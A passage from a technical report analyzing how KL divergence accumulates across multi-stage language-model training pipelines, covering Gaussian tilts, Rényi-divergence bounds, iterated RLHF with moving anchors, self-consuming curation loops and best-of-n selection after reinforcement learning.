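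If there are only a few possible outputs, the best-of-nm rule still holds but the cross-term formula doesn't. The cross-term formula relies on a KL formula that Beirami and colleagues showed is only an upper bound. In the earlier example with two equally likely outputs, applying best-of-4 twice gives a cross-term of 0.17 nats, compared with 0.56 from the formula. The first round already returns the better output 15 times out of 16, so the second can change little.

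### Exponential tilts

Suppose the earlier stage is KL-penalized reinforcement learning that reaches its exact optimum, an exponential tilt of reward r₁ with strength β₁. Then ln(P1/P0) is β₁r₁ minus a constant, and the constant cancels from the cross-term:

cross-term = β₁·(E_P2[r₁] − E_P1[r₁]).

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) proves a more general version and notes that this form is hard to find in the literature. The later stage can be of any kind, such as best-of-n, a filter or more reinforcement learning. A developer can estimate the cross-term by scoring samples from before and after the later stage with the earlier stage's reward model, without computing density ratios. At β₁ = 10, a later stage that raises the average of r₁ by 0.1 makes the total KL 1 nat larger than the sum of the per-stage figures.

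In the formula, the cross-term is zero if a later stage leaves the average of r₁ unchanged, so the per-stage KL figures add up. If the later stage raises that average, their sum understates the total. Later stages usually optimize for something close to what earlier stages optimized for, so the sum is probably too low more often than too high.

Two tilts with Gaussian rewards show the full range of outcomes. Let r₁ and r₂ have standard deviation σ under P0 and correlation ρ, with a joint Gaussian distribution. Tilting by r₂ with strength β₂ raises the average of r₂ by β₂σ² and carries the average of r₁ up by ρβ₂σ². The cross-term is then ρβ₁β₂σ². Writing K₁ and K₂ for the stage figures (β₁σ)²/2 and (β₂σ)²/2, the total is

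KL(P2‖P0) = K₁ + K₂ + 2ρ·√(K₁K₂).

For two stages of 2 nats each, this gives:

| Correlation between the two rewards | Total in nats |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 2 |
| 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 |

At ρ = 0 the KL figures add. At ρ = −1 the later reward is the reverse of the earlier one, and two equal stages cancel. At ρ = 1 the square roots of the KL figures add, so √K = √K₁ + √K₂, and two equal stages give four times the KL of one. The square roots add because each is proportional to how far its tilt moves the average reward, and both tilts move it in the same direction. The growth is even faster over many rounds of tilting. Reward models that share errors have a higher ρ than their designers may expect.

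The KL figures add at ρ = 0 because of a more general rule. If two features of an answer, such as tone and factual accuracy, are independent under D, and one stage selects only on the first while the other selects only on the second, the stages' KL figures add exactly. Van Erven and Harremoës prove this kind of additivity for every order of Rényi divergence. Zero correlation is enough for Gaussian rewards because it implies independence there, but it is not enough for rewards in general.

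### Stage figures alone don't limit the total

In the Gaussian example, the total can't exceed (√K₁ + √K₂)², so a developer who knows the two stage figures can work out the worst case. A bound of this kind holds for Gaussian distributions in general. *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions* builds on a proof by Zhang and colleagues that KL divergence between Gaussians obeys a weakened triangle inequality. Distributions over text aren't Gaussian, and without that assumption the stage figures no longer limit the total.

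Take some event with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰ under D. It could be one particular passage of 100 tokens, if the human distribution gives each token a probability of about 1/e. Suppose reinforcement learning finds that the reward model likes this passage and raises its probability to 0.01. A later stage raises it to 0.5. Both stages scale all other outputs by a common factor. The calculation, worked here, is:

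- Stage 1: 0.01·ln(0.01/e⁻¹⁰⁰) + 0.99·ln 0.99 = 0.94 nats
- Stage 2: 0.5·ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.99) = 1.61 nats
- Total: 0.5·ln(0.5/e⁻¹⁰⁰) + 0.5·ln 0.5 = 49.3 nats

The per-stage KL figures sum to 2.56 nats, and the cross-term adds the other 46.7. After stage 1, the passage's log density ratio is 95.4, but its weight in the average is only 0.01 because the passage is still uncommon. Stage 2 makes the passage common, which raises the weight on that same logarithm to 0.5. Best-of-69 sampling could have this effect if the scorer ranked the passage above all other outputs and scored the rest equally, with ties broken at random.

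A rarer event makes the gap wider. If the event's probability rises from e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to 0.001 in the first stage and to 0.22 in the second, each stage has a KL divergence of 0.99 nats, but the total is 219 nats. Making the event rarer still can raise the total without limit while each stage stays below 1 nat, so the two stage figures alone cannot give an upper bound on the total.

A developer could easily overlook the first stage's contribution. There is a 37% chance that none of 100 samples from P1 contains the passage, in which case a KL divergence estimated from those samples would be near zero. Max-divergence does show the contribution, at 95.4 nats for the first stage and 3.9 for the second.

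### A limit that does hold

To limit the total, a developer needs to know more about the earlier stage than its average log ratio. Write R_α(P‖Q) for the Rényi divergence of order α. For any s > 0,

KL(P2‖P0) ≤ (1 + 1/s)·KL(P2‖P1) + R₁₊ₛ(P1‖P0).

The proof needs a limit on how far the later stage can raise the average of ln(P1/P0). A standard result, the Gibbs variational principle, which Dymetman derives from the same identity as the cross-term, supplies one. For any function f of the outputs,

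E_P2[f] ≤ KL(P2‖P1) + ln E_P1[exp(f)].

With f = s·ln(P1/P0), the last term becomes ln E_P1[(P1/P0)ˢ], which equals s·R₁₊ₛ(P1‖P0) by definition. Dividing both sides by s and then adding KL(P2‖P1) gives the bound.

The choice of s trades one term against the other. A small s keeps the Rényi divergence close to the earlier stage's KL divergence, but multiplies the later stage's figure by a large number. As s grows without limit, the multiplier falls to 1 and the Rényi divergence rises to max-divergence:

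KL(P2‖P0) ≤ KL(P2‖P1) + max-divergence(P1‖P0).

This version follows directly because the average of ln(P1/P0) cannot exceed its maximum. At s = 1, the upper bound is twice the later stage's KL divergence plus the earlier stage's Rényi divergence of order 2. *Shifted Composition III* (Altschuler and Chewi, 2024) uses that case to analyze algorithms that draw samples from a target distribution.

All of these follow from an inequality in the theory of data privacy. Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, proves a weak triangle inequality for Rényi divergence: for α > 1 and p, q > 1 with 1/p + 1/q = 1,

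R_α(P‖Q) ≤ [(α − 1/p)/(α − 1)]·R_pα(P‖M) + R_q(α−1/p)(M‖Q),

where M is any intermediate distribution. Set 1/p = 1 − (α−1)/s and let α fall toward 1. The bracket is then exactly 1 + 1/s, the order pα tends to 1, and the order q(α − 1/p) equals 1 + s. With P2, P1 and P0 in place of P, M and Q, this is the limit above.

The limit is as good as one could ask for in the cases already worked out. For a hard filter, the Rényi divergence is ln(1/a) at every order, so letting s grow gives the plain sum. For Gaussian tilts, R₁₊ₛ is (1+s)K₁, and the best choice, s = √(K₂/K₁), gives (√K₁ + √K₂)², the true total at ρ = 1. For best-of-16 followed by a quantilizer at q = 0.1, Mroueh's formula for the Rényi divergence of best-of-n gives the following limits, compared with a true total of 5.03 nats:

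| s | Order of the Rényi divergence | Limit in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6.72 |
| 4 | 5 | 5.26 |
| 27 | 28 | 5.04 |
| No limit | Infinity | 5.08 |

For the 100-token passage, the limit at s = 0.048 is 49.3 nats, which is the exact total. Stage 1 has a KL divergence of 0.94 nats but a Rényi divergence of about 14 nats at order 1.048, so a very small increase in the order is enough to reveal the rare passage's effect. The limit is exact because, by van Erven and Harremoës's results, the two sides are equal when P2 is proportional to P1·(P1/P0)ˢ, meaning that the later stage continues the earlier stage's change in the same direction.

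For a longer pipeline, a developer can apply the inequality repeatedly, splitting off the earliest stage each time. The developer then needs a Rényi divergence of order above 1 for every stage except the last, where KL divergence is enough. This is useful for reinforcement learning with an unbounded Gaussian reward, where the max-divergence is infinite.

Rényi figures also give better limits on harm. Mironov restates a result, due to Langlois and colleagues, that an event with probability ε under Q has probability at most (ε·exp(R_α(P‖Q)))^((α−1)/α) under P. For a Gaussian tilt with KL divergence K, the Rényi divergence is αK. Choosing the best α, as worked here, gives

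p ≤ exp(−(√ln(1/ε) − √K)²), provided that K < ln(1/ε).

For a one-in-a-million harm and a tilt of 2 nats, the formula gives a limit of 0.5%, compared with 19% from KL divergence alone. Suppose a developer applies two such tilts with the same reward and adds the figures to get 4 nats. The formula then gives a limit of 5%. But the true total is 8 nats, for which the limit is 45%. If the harmful outputs are the ones with the highest rewards, their actual probability is 23%, more than four times the limit the developer calculated.

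### How privacy budgets differ

Differential privacy is a standard for publishing statistics about a group without exposing any one person in it. An analysis meets the standard at level ε if changing one person's record can't make any published result more than e^ε times as likely, which caps max-divergence at ε. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, describes privacy budgeting, in which a designer fixes a total level and divides it among the analyses. This works because the levels of separate analyses add. Mironov shows that Rényi divergences of a given order also add, even if someone chooses a later analysis after seeing earlier results.

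Privacy budgeting is a poor model for a pipeline whose stages all act on one answer. In a privacy budget, the same two datasets are compared throughout, one with a person's original record and one with the changed record. Each analysis produces a further result, and the total applies to the whole list of results. A pipeline produces only one answer, and each stage's KL divergence is measured from a different reference distribution. Privacy budgeting is a good model for an assistant that answers many unrelated questions, because the KL divergences of the separate answers do add.

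The closer match is group privacy, which concerns changes to several people's records. Changing one record and then another gives a chain of three datasets, and the distributions of published results form a chain like P0, P1 and P2. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, bound the Rényi divergence from changing one record by cα at every order α, where c depends on the analysis. The values of c add across separate analyses, so k analyses with the same c have a total of kc. Changing k records in a single analysis can raise its value to k²c, and analyses that add Gaussian noise reach that figure. The square appears for the same reason as in the tilts with ρ = 1, where two stages of 2 nats made 8. When the Rényi divergence is bounded at only one order, Mironov's guarantee for two changed records triples the bound and halves the order at which it holds. Max-divergence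 bounds add both across analyses and along a chain.

Privacy researchers also rejected KL divergence as a guarantee because it gives too little weight to rare events. Steinke writes that a KL limit low enough to exclude bad algorithms would also exclude all the good ones. For privacy, max-divergence has the opposite fault, because events too rare to matter can dominate it. Rényi divergence is one of several compromises between the two.

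A privacy level of ε limits the density ratio in both directions, so no result can become much more or much less likely. Bun and Steinke show that the KL divergence is then at most ε²/2, or 0.005 nats for ε = 0.1. This bound doesn't apply to filters, because they reduce the probability of everything they reject to zero. A filter with the same upper limit on the density ratio keeps about 90% of its input and has a KL divergence of 0.1 nats, 20 times as much.

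## Repeated training rounds with a moving anchor

Developers often run the same stage several times. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, they may collect ratings of the newest model's answers, retrain the reward model on those ratings and fine-tune again. *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025), on a video-understanding model from the Chinese company Kuaishou, describes a longer loop. A model trained by reinforcement learning generates new examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model enters the next round of reinforcement learning.

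Each round's KL penalty needs an anchor, commonly the model at the start of that round. The measured KL therefore restarts from zero each round and excludes movement from earlier rounds. After ten rounds of 1 nat each, the latest measurement is still 1 nat, however far the model has moved from D.

### How the total grows

Suppose k rounds optimize the same reward, which is Gaussian under D with standard deviation σ. Each round reaches its exact optimum, a tilt of strength β relative to the last policy. The exponents of successive tilts add, so k tilts equal a single tilt of strength kβ. Tilting leaves σ unchanged, so every round has the same KL divergence from the last policy, K = (βσ)²/2. The total from D is

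(kβσ)²/2 = k²K.

Four rounds of 1 nat each therefore put the model 16 nats from D. The four readings sum to only 4 nats, and the cross-terms add the other 12. The table, calculated for this report, also tracks a harm that has a one-in-a-million probability under D and occurs in the answers with the highest rewards.

| Rounds | KL from the last policy | KL from D | Probability of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
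| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.04% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 30% |
| 4 | 1 | 16 | 82% |

If developers retrain the reward model between rounds, the rewards differ from round to round. For k rounds of K nats each, with jointly Gaussian rewards in which every pair has correlation ρ, the total is K·(k + k(k−1)ρ). Four rounds of 1 nat give 4 nats at ρ = 0, 10 nats at ρ = 0.5 and 16 nats at ρ = 1. Fresh ratings can lower ρ by correcting old errors, but reward models that share most of their training data probably stay highly correlated.

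If every round instead measures its penalty from D, the objective doesn't depend on where training started. Its optimum is the same tilt of D in every round, so once a policy reaches it, further rounds don't change the policy and the total stays at K. In practice a round may stop short of the optimum, and later rounds will then move closer to it. A new reward model also changes the optimum, but the new distance from D depends on that reward's spread under D, not on the number of earlier rounds.

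The anchor and the starting point are separate choices. A developer can continue training from the last policy and still penalize its distance from D.

### Best-of-n with a moving anchor

In *BOND*, the policy learns to imitate the anchor's best-of-n outputs and then becomes the new anchor. M rounds therefore amount to best-of-nᴹ on the original model, so a small n is enough for strong selection. The practical version, J-BOND, uses n = 2. Google DeepMind used it to fine-tune several of its open models, including Gemma 1.1.

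The total KL grows more slowly here than with Gaussian tilts. For continuous scores, exact best-of-2 has a KL divergence of 0.19 nats from the last policy in every round. After M rounds the total is

M·ln 2 − 1 + 2⁻ᴹ.

After ten rounds of best-of-2, the KL divergence from the starting model is 5.93 nats. The per-round readings sum to 1.93 nats, and the k² rule would have given 19.3. Growth is close to linear because best-of-2, unlike a Gaussian tilt, narrows the spread of scores, which leaves the next round less to gain. The cap on the density ratio still doubles every round and reaches 1,024 after ten.

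The experiments are consistent with this. On a summarization task, repeated distillation with n = 2 or n = 4 gave about the same reward at each level of KL as single-stage distillation with n up to 16, but it kept improving after the single-stage runs had leveled off. With J-BOND on a Gemma model, KL from the starting model rose linearly. The researchers consider it an advantage that the developer doesn't have to choose a penalty strength in advance, but this is a drawback for safety because only the length of training then limits the total KL. They also warn that too large an n eventually causes overoptimization, and a moving anchor reaches a large n if training goes on long enough.

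How the anchor moves also affects how far the policy drifts from the starting model. The researchers compared an anchor that jumped to the current policy every 50 steps with one that moved 2% of the way toward it at every step. Both runs gained the same reward, but the run with the gradual anchor ended with much lower KL from the starting model, so some of the drift in the other run had not increased reward.

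### Restarting or continuing after each round

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested where each round should start. They ran four rounds on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human feedback, and collected preferences on 1,000 instructions per round. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human raters, and its "gold" scores served as the true objective. In each round, they trained a proxy reward model with 70 or 160 million parameters on those preferences, then optimized a 410-million-parameter language model against it for 6,000 steps. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

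In the first round, gold scores collapsed once the policy's KL from the supervised model (the model before any reinforcement learning) exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the supervised model each time kept positive gold scores even at high KL. The proxy reward model had improved, most of all when the researchers trained it on the preferences from every round so far. The same KL can therefore do much less damage with a better reward model. But improvement slowed after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained in every configuration.

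The researchers compared three ways to start a round:

- **Restart from the supervised model.** This was the most robust choice, and neither alternative achieved better gold scores for a given KL. Its drawback is that each policy has to start over, which limits what continued optimization could gain.
- **Continue from the last policy.** These runs began later rounds at much higher KL. They overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, with average gold scores no higher than zero in rounds three and four. Runs that restarted, with preference data combined in the same way, improved every round.
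- **Start partway between.** The researchers averaged the weights of the last round's starting model and its final policy. Gold scores improved steadily on average, but the seeds that had overoptimized badly did not recover.

The Gaussian example gives a rough estimate for the partway option. If averaging weights averaged log-probabilities in the same proportion, which is only approximately true, starting each round halfway would put the fourth policy 2.5 tilts from D. At 1 nat per round, that is 6.25 nats, compared with 16 for continuing and 1 for restarting. Starting partway slows the growth, but in the long run the total still rises with the square of the number of rounds. Wolf and colleagues suspect that this option could match or overtake restarting after more rounds, and it benefited substantially from the larger proxy.

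The experiment is better evidence about starting points than about anchors, because the KL penalty was very weak. Its weight was 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 nats from the anchor lowered the reward by 0.02. In the preference model behind these rewards, a gap of 0.02 means raters prefer the higher-scoring answer 50.5% of the time. Continuing from the last round's policy with a strong penalty for diverging from the supervised model might have worked better.

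### Cumulative KL over four different tasks

When the rounds have different goals, total KL need not grow with the square of the number of rounds. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* provides measurements to check this. After training on each of four tasks (Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions), the researchers measured KL from both the previous model and the original Qwen model. They switched off GRPO's KL penalty to make the comparison with evolution strategies fair, so no anchor restrained either method.

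The table gives KL from the original model in nats, averaged over three runs, with evolution strategies first and GRPO second. The last row, calculated here from the individual runs, sums the four KL readings between consecutive models.

| After training on | Countdown prompts | Mathematics prompts | Chemistry prompts | BoolQ prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 0.206 / 0.376 | 0.062 / 0.052 | 0.132 / 0.040 | 0.133 / 0.049 |
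| Mathematics | 0.436 / 0.420 | 0.178 / 0.069 | 0.755 / 0.087 | 0.355 / 0.072 |
| Chemistry | 0.536 / 0.435 | 0.250 / 0.093 | 2.541 / 1.297 | 0.545 / 1.904 |
| BoolQ | 0.551 / 0.435 | 0.288 / 0.091 | 2.013 / 1.282 | 0.545 / 0.194 |
| Sum of the four stage readings | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.224 / 0.077 | 2.456 / 1.420 | 0.523 / 1.774 |

In most columns, the stage readings sum to close to the final total. On Countdown prompts, the model trained with evolution strategies ended 0.55 nats from the original model, and its stage readings sum to 0.53. If all four stages had pushed in the same direction, as repeated tilts on one reward do, the total would have been about 2.0 nats.

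The way the model's weights changed may explain this. Under evolution strategies, their distance from the original weights was 87 after one task and 173 after four. Four equal steps in unrelated directions would double the distance, which is about what happened here, while four in the same direction would quadruple it. The paper's theory is that evolution strategies mostly take a random walk through directions that don't affect the task. For small changes, KL grows roughly with the square of the distance moved, so the KL from each unrelated step roughly adds to the total.

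Several totals stopped growing or fell. During the last stage, GRPO's readings on the first three sets of prompts barely changed, while its BoolQ reading dropped from 1.904 to 0.194 nats. The spread of the three runs implies that a single run caused the drop. That run had drifted about 5.5 nats on BoolQ prompts while training on chemistry, and training on BoolQ brought it back. That one run is a clear case of a large negative cross-term. When the researchers repeated the experiment once with a smaller Llama model, every reading rose at every stage.

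Behavior can keep changing while the total holds steady. In the last stage under evolution strategies, KL on Countdown prompts rose by only 0.015 nats while average accuracy on the puzzle fell from 73% to 65%. Accuracy varied widely between runs, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

### What later training can undo

The run that returned on BoolQ may be a lucky case. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied whether later training stages can reverse earlier ones. They used survey questions on which two demographic groups give different majority answers, and varied each group's share of the training answers. All the training sequences they compared began with supervised fine-tuning. Some then used GRPO, direct preference optimization (DPO), or both. DPO raises the probability of a chosen answer relative to a rejected one.

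When models answered directly, every training sequence exaggerated the imbalance in its data on the questions the data covered. DPO followed by GRPO exaggerated it least, and the reverse order exaggerated it more. The researchers suggest that DPO makes a model so confident that its sampled answers mostly agree, which leaves little for GRPO to learn from because it relies on differences in reward among those answers.

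The researchers next tried to restore balance in eleven versions of a Llama model, whose agreement with Democratic respondents ranged from almost none to almost complete. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mix of data succeeded from every starting point. DPO on an even mix left each model close to its initial preference. For some starting points, no mix of data restored balance in sequences that included GRPO.

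The study measures agreement rather than KL, but its results suggest a reason for the failures that Wolf and colleagues saw. They attribute the low scores of runs that continued from the last policy partly to falling entropy, meaning the policy's answers had become less varied. Reinforcement learning reweights answers a model already produces, so it has trouble bringing back those the model has almost stopped giving, whereas supervised fine-tuning can restore them directly.

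### Filtering and retraining in a loop

The anchor can also move without reinforcement learning. If people select some of a model's outputs and the next model trains on them, each round selects from the previous round's distribution. For example, the image generator Midjourney offers four images per request, and users ask for a larger version of the one they prefer. The public dataset JourneyDB collects these enlarged images, and future models may train on them.

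Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyze a training loop in which a curator sees m outputs and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the output's reward. One round makes any output at most m times as likely, so after t rounds it is at most mᵗ times as likely as it was at the start. With four images per request, the limit after five rounds is 1,024 times.

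As m grows, each round approaches an exponential tilt of strength 1. In that limit, t rounds produce exactly the policy that KL-regularized reinforcement learning would reach from the first model with a penalty weight of 1/t. Adding a round of curation therefore has the same effect as weakening the penalty in a single round of reinforcement learning, even though the loop has no explicit penalty. With a Gaussian reward, the total follows the k² rule.

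The paper also proves that the loop maximizes the curator's reward. The average of exp(r) rises every round by at least an amount proportional to the variance of exp(r), until nearly all outputs have the highest available reward. If a share s of the first model's outputs has that reward, the loop converges to the first model's distribution restricted to those outputs, which is also the result of a hard filter with acceptance rate s. The density ratio relative to the first model therefore never exceeds 1/s, and the total KL never exceeds ln(1/s), or 6.9 nats if one output in a thousand has the top reward. A Gaussian reward has no maximum, so the total KL has no such ceiling. The proofs assume that each new model reproduces its training distribution exactly.

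In one experiment, the researchers generated 50,000 small images per round, kept 2,500 and retrained the model on those. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an airplane, the model produced almost only airplanes within ten rounds. The researchers then rewarded the classifier's confidence in whichever of the ten classes it chose. This reward was not designed to favor any class, but the class proportions became more and more unequal because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

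A quantilizer has the same problem if it trains on its own outputs. Suppose a model learns from a record of past outputs and their scores, and is asked for outputs in the top 5%. If its outputs replace the record, the next round's top 5% is the top 0.25% of D, and after four rounds the target is the top 1 in 160,000 of D. Compared only with its own record, each round still looks like quantilizing at q = 0.05, with a density ratio of 20. Keeping some human data slows the drift but may not stop it. If every new record is half human data and half the latest outputs, the density ratio relative to D is 20 after one round, 210 after two and 2,110 after three.

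A sequence of small steps can end at a dangerous policy, though some people may find it safer than asking at once for work far beyond the human range, since each round's outputs resemble the previous round's. Taylor's guarantee depends on the density ratio relative to D, and that ratio grows whether the steps are small or large.

### How reference data change the limit

A loop can stay near its origin if enough of each round's training data comes from a fixed reference distribution. Let α be the reference share, and let R be the largest density ratio of the current model to the reference. In Ferbach and colleagues' loop, one round turns R into at most

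α + (1−α)·m·R.

If (1−α)·m is below 1, the ratio in a loop that starts at the reference distribution never exceeds α/(1 − (1−α)m). The paper proves that the logarithm of this bound limits the KL divergence. The calculation here shows that the same limit applies to max-divergence, so Taylor's guarantee holds for any number of rounds if the reference data come from D.

With four options per choice, more than 75% of the data must be reference data, and with sixteen options, more than 93.75%. With 90% reference data and four options, no output ever becomes more than 1.5 times as likely as in the reference data. The quantilizer that samples from the top 5% needs more than 95% human data, and with 99% human data, its density ratio levels off at 24.75.

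Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, allow curators to disagree and choose inconsistently. They prove that, above the same threshold, the loop converges to a single limit wherever it starts, and its distance from that limit shrinks by a constant factor each round. It is not known whether the loop converges below the threshold when the number of options is finite.

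The paper also shows that the limit is unstable without reference data. If two outputs almost tie for the highest reward, a tiny error in the reward can decide which one eventually dominates. Reference data remove this sensitivity under the paper's conditions.

When curators choose from an unlimited pool, the paper gives the limit explicitly:

P*(x) = P_ref(x) · α / (1 − (1−α)·Q(x)/c),

where Q(x) is the average of exp(reward) over curators and c is the average of Q under P*. A calculation for this report shows how far away that limit can be. Suppose 1% of reference outputs have a flaw that curators like, which makes Q e² times as large for those outputs as for the rest.

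| Reference share of training data | Share of flawed outputs in the limit |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 50% | 43% |
| 90% | 2.5% |

At 50% the loop is stable, but flawed outputs become 43 times as common as in the reference data. A single round with no reference data would raise their share to only 7%. Convergence is therefore a poor test of safety unless the developer also works out where the loop converges.

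All of these results assume that curators' preferences stay fixed. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let preferences drift toward whatever the model produces in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, and cite evidence that biased AI writing assistants shift their users' opinions. Without reference data, their system can settle on any one output, with users' preferences fixed on its features. They prove that this happens when the output already has most of the probability and users' preferences are already close to it. With enough reference data, the system converges to the same equilibrium from any starting point.

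In RLHF, developers rely on fresh ratings to correct the reward model between rounds. If the raters' preferences have moved with the model, new ratings will correct less of the drift.

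## Best-of-n selection on a model already trained by reinforcement learning

Best-of-n usually comes last in a pipeline, after reinforcement learning, and selects among the model's answers without changing the model further. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that a developer can still measure the KL divergence of the selected answers from any other policy. The result depends on which policy is the reference. Selection may look almost harmless when measured against the trained model, because that model has few different answers left to choose from.

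### An early test of the combination

In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues compared reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection, separately and together. They trained versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to answer open-ended questions by searching the web through a text browser. They first trained the models to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations. They also collected about 21,500 human comparisons between pairs of model answers and trained a reward model on most of them.

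They used this reward model for reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty measured from the imitation model. They also used it for best-of-n selection, in which the system wrote 4, 16 or 64 answers and returned the one with the highest score.

With the largest model, at 175 billion parameters, people preferred the imitation model's best-of-64 answers to its single answers 68% of the time. They preferred the reinforcement-learned model's single answers to the imitation model's 58% of the time. Using both methods gave little benefit over selection alone. If the two gains had added on the log-odds scale that the reward model uses, the combination would have beaten the imitation model's single answers about 75% of the time, by this report's calculation. The team left reinforcement learning out of its main systems. People preferred answers from the best of these systems, the largest imitation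 model with best-of-64, to the demonstrators' own answers 56% of the time.

Nakano and colleagues suggest two reasons why the gains from the two stages didn't add together. Both stages optimized the same reward model, so they could exploit the same errors. Reinforcement learning also lowers the policy's entropy, so 64 drafts from the resulting model vary less than 64 from the imitation model.

The design can't distinguish between these explanations, because both conditions held whenever the team combined the methods. Selecting with a separate reward model would have tested the first, and restoring the trained policy's variety would have tested the second. The reward model's own scores could also tell the explanations apart, which human preferences alone can't do. If shared errors were the cause, selection would keep raising the score while people saw no improvement, whereas lost variety would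 make the score itself rise less.

A third possibility is that the reward model scored answers from the policy trained by reinforcement learning less reliably, because the reward model's training data came mainly from imitation and best-of-n policies. The team mentions this as one reason why best-of-n selection did better than reinforcement learning.

### How much variety each stage removes

Programming tasks allow a cleaner test because unit tests can be used both to compute the training reward and to check the final answers. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen coding model by reinforcement learning, using the share of tests passed as the reward. They then measured how often the model solved a problem in one attempt and how often it succeeded at least once in 128 attempts.

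| Problem set | Attempts | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 1 | 21.1% | 25.7% |
| CodeContests | 128 | 54.1% | 51.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | 1 | 21.1% | 26.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 128 | 51.0% | 49.3% |

Errors in a learned reward model can't explain the fall at 128 attempts, because none was used. The entropy of the model's outputs also dropped toward zero. A loss of variety can therefore make a trained model a worse starting point for selecting from many attempts. The fall was small, though, and the trained model still did better with few attempts.

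Other training stages besides reinforcement learning also remove variety from a model's answers. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, studied OLMo-2-7B, an open model whose developers released a version after every training stage. They drew ten answers to each prompt from each version, then fed the answers in sequence to a separate language model. Their diversity score reflects how hard the tenth answer was to predict after the other nine, weighted by how plausible the answers were individually.

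| Version | AlpacaEval prompts | NoveltyBench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.329 | 0.369 |
| After DPO | 0.286 | 0.312 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.281 | 0.303 |

Supervised fine-tuning, which moves a model toward its example answers, caused most of the drop in the score. If human demonstrators wrote those answers, narrowing at this stage isn't in itself a departure from D. The later stages lowered the score by another 15% on AlpacaEval and 18% on NoveltyBench, nearly all of it during DPO.

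The small effect of reinforcement learning may not hold for other tasks. OLMo-2's final stage rewarded answers that a program could check, whereas these prompts were mostly open-ended. The score also depends on which patterns the separate model can recognize. In addition, the researchers dropped 111 of 300 prompts because some answers were too short.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that the stage at which a model loses most of its diversity depends on how developers train it. The paper compared a Think version and an Instruct version of a model, both trained with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Think lost most of its diversity during supervised fine-tuning, and Instruct during DPO. Reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's diversity from Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, but increased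 Think's diversity on most tasks. A third version, trained only with reinforcement learning, kept a median of 94% of the base model's diversity. A developer therefore can't assume that reinforcement learning always reduces diversity, or that it caused most of the loss in a particular model.

Narrowing also happens within an answer. Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. It was lower in alignment-trained models, and it fell further as answers got longer. Those models also responded less to changes in the sampling method.

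### Why the best-of-n formula fails on a narrow policy

The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n selection from the model it samples, ln n − (n−1)/n, gives 1.84 nats for best-of-16 regardless of the model. But in the two-output example from Beirami and colleagues, the true divergence stays below 0.69 nats. Reinforcement learning can leave a model with nearly as few likely answers, so the formula can overstate the divergence there too.

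The lower figure is correct for the last stage, but it doesn't measure how far the system has already moved. Suppose D contains 1,000 equally likely answers to a question, all with different scores, and reinforcement learning narrows these to a few equally likely answers. The table, calculated for this report, shows what best-of-16 adds.

| Answers left after training | KL from D after training | KL added by best-of-16 | Total KL from D |
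|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (no narrowing) | 0 | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| 10 | 4.61 | 1.73 | 6.34 |
| 4 | 5.52 | 1.33 | 6.85 |
| 2 | 6.21 | 0.69 | 6.91 |
| 1 | 6.91 | 0 | 6.91 |

In the last row, all sixteen drafts are identical, so selection has no effect. Yet the system's KL divergence from D is as large as it can be for any system that uses these 1,000 answers. A developer who saw only the last stage's figure would rank the rows by distance from D in almost the reverse of the correct order.

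In the table, the formula is also fairly accurate even with ten answers. It fails badly only when ε, the probability of the highest-scoring answer, is well above 1/n. Beirami and colleagues prove that the error is at least about ln(nε) as n grows. Over 100 tokens, a branching factor of 1.2 corresponds to about 83 million equally likely answers, and a factor of 1.02 to about seven. The formula should therefore usually hold for long free-text answers, even after reinforcement learning, but it is less dependable for short ones.

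Tied scores cause the same problem even when every answer has different wording. Suppose a check either passes or fails an answer, and the starting model passes 20% of the time. Best-of-16 raises this to 97%, with a KL divergence of 1.44 nats from the starting model. If reinforcement learning first raises the pass rate to 90% without changing the relative probabilities within the passing or failing group, the divergence is 1.15 nats, and best-of-16 then adds only 0.11 relative to the trained model. The total divergence from the starting model is 1.61 nats, which is more than selection alone produces and more than the sum of the two stages' divergences.

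For models whose answers all have different scores, Beirami and colleagues give a better estimate that requires only n and the probability the model gave to the returned answer. In the ten-answer row above, the estimate for the top answer is 1.76 nats, compared with a true average of 1.73. They conjecture that the estimate is never too low on average, and tens of thousands of numerical tests are consistent with this. Like the formula, the estimate measures only the distance from the model that wrote the drafts.

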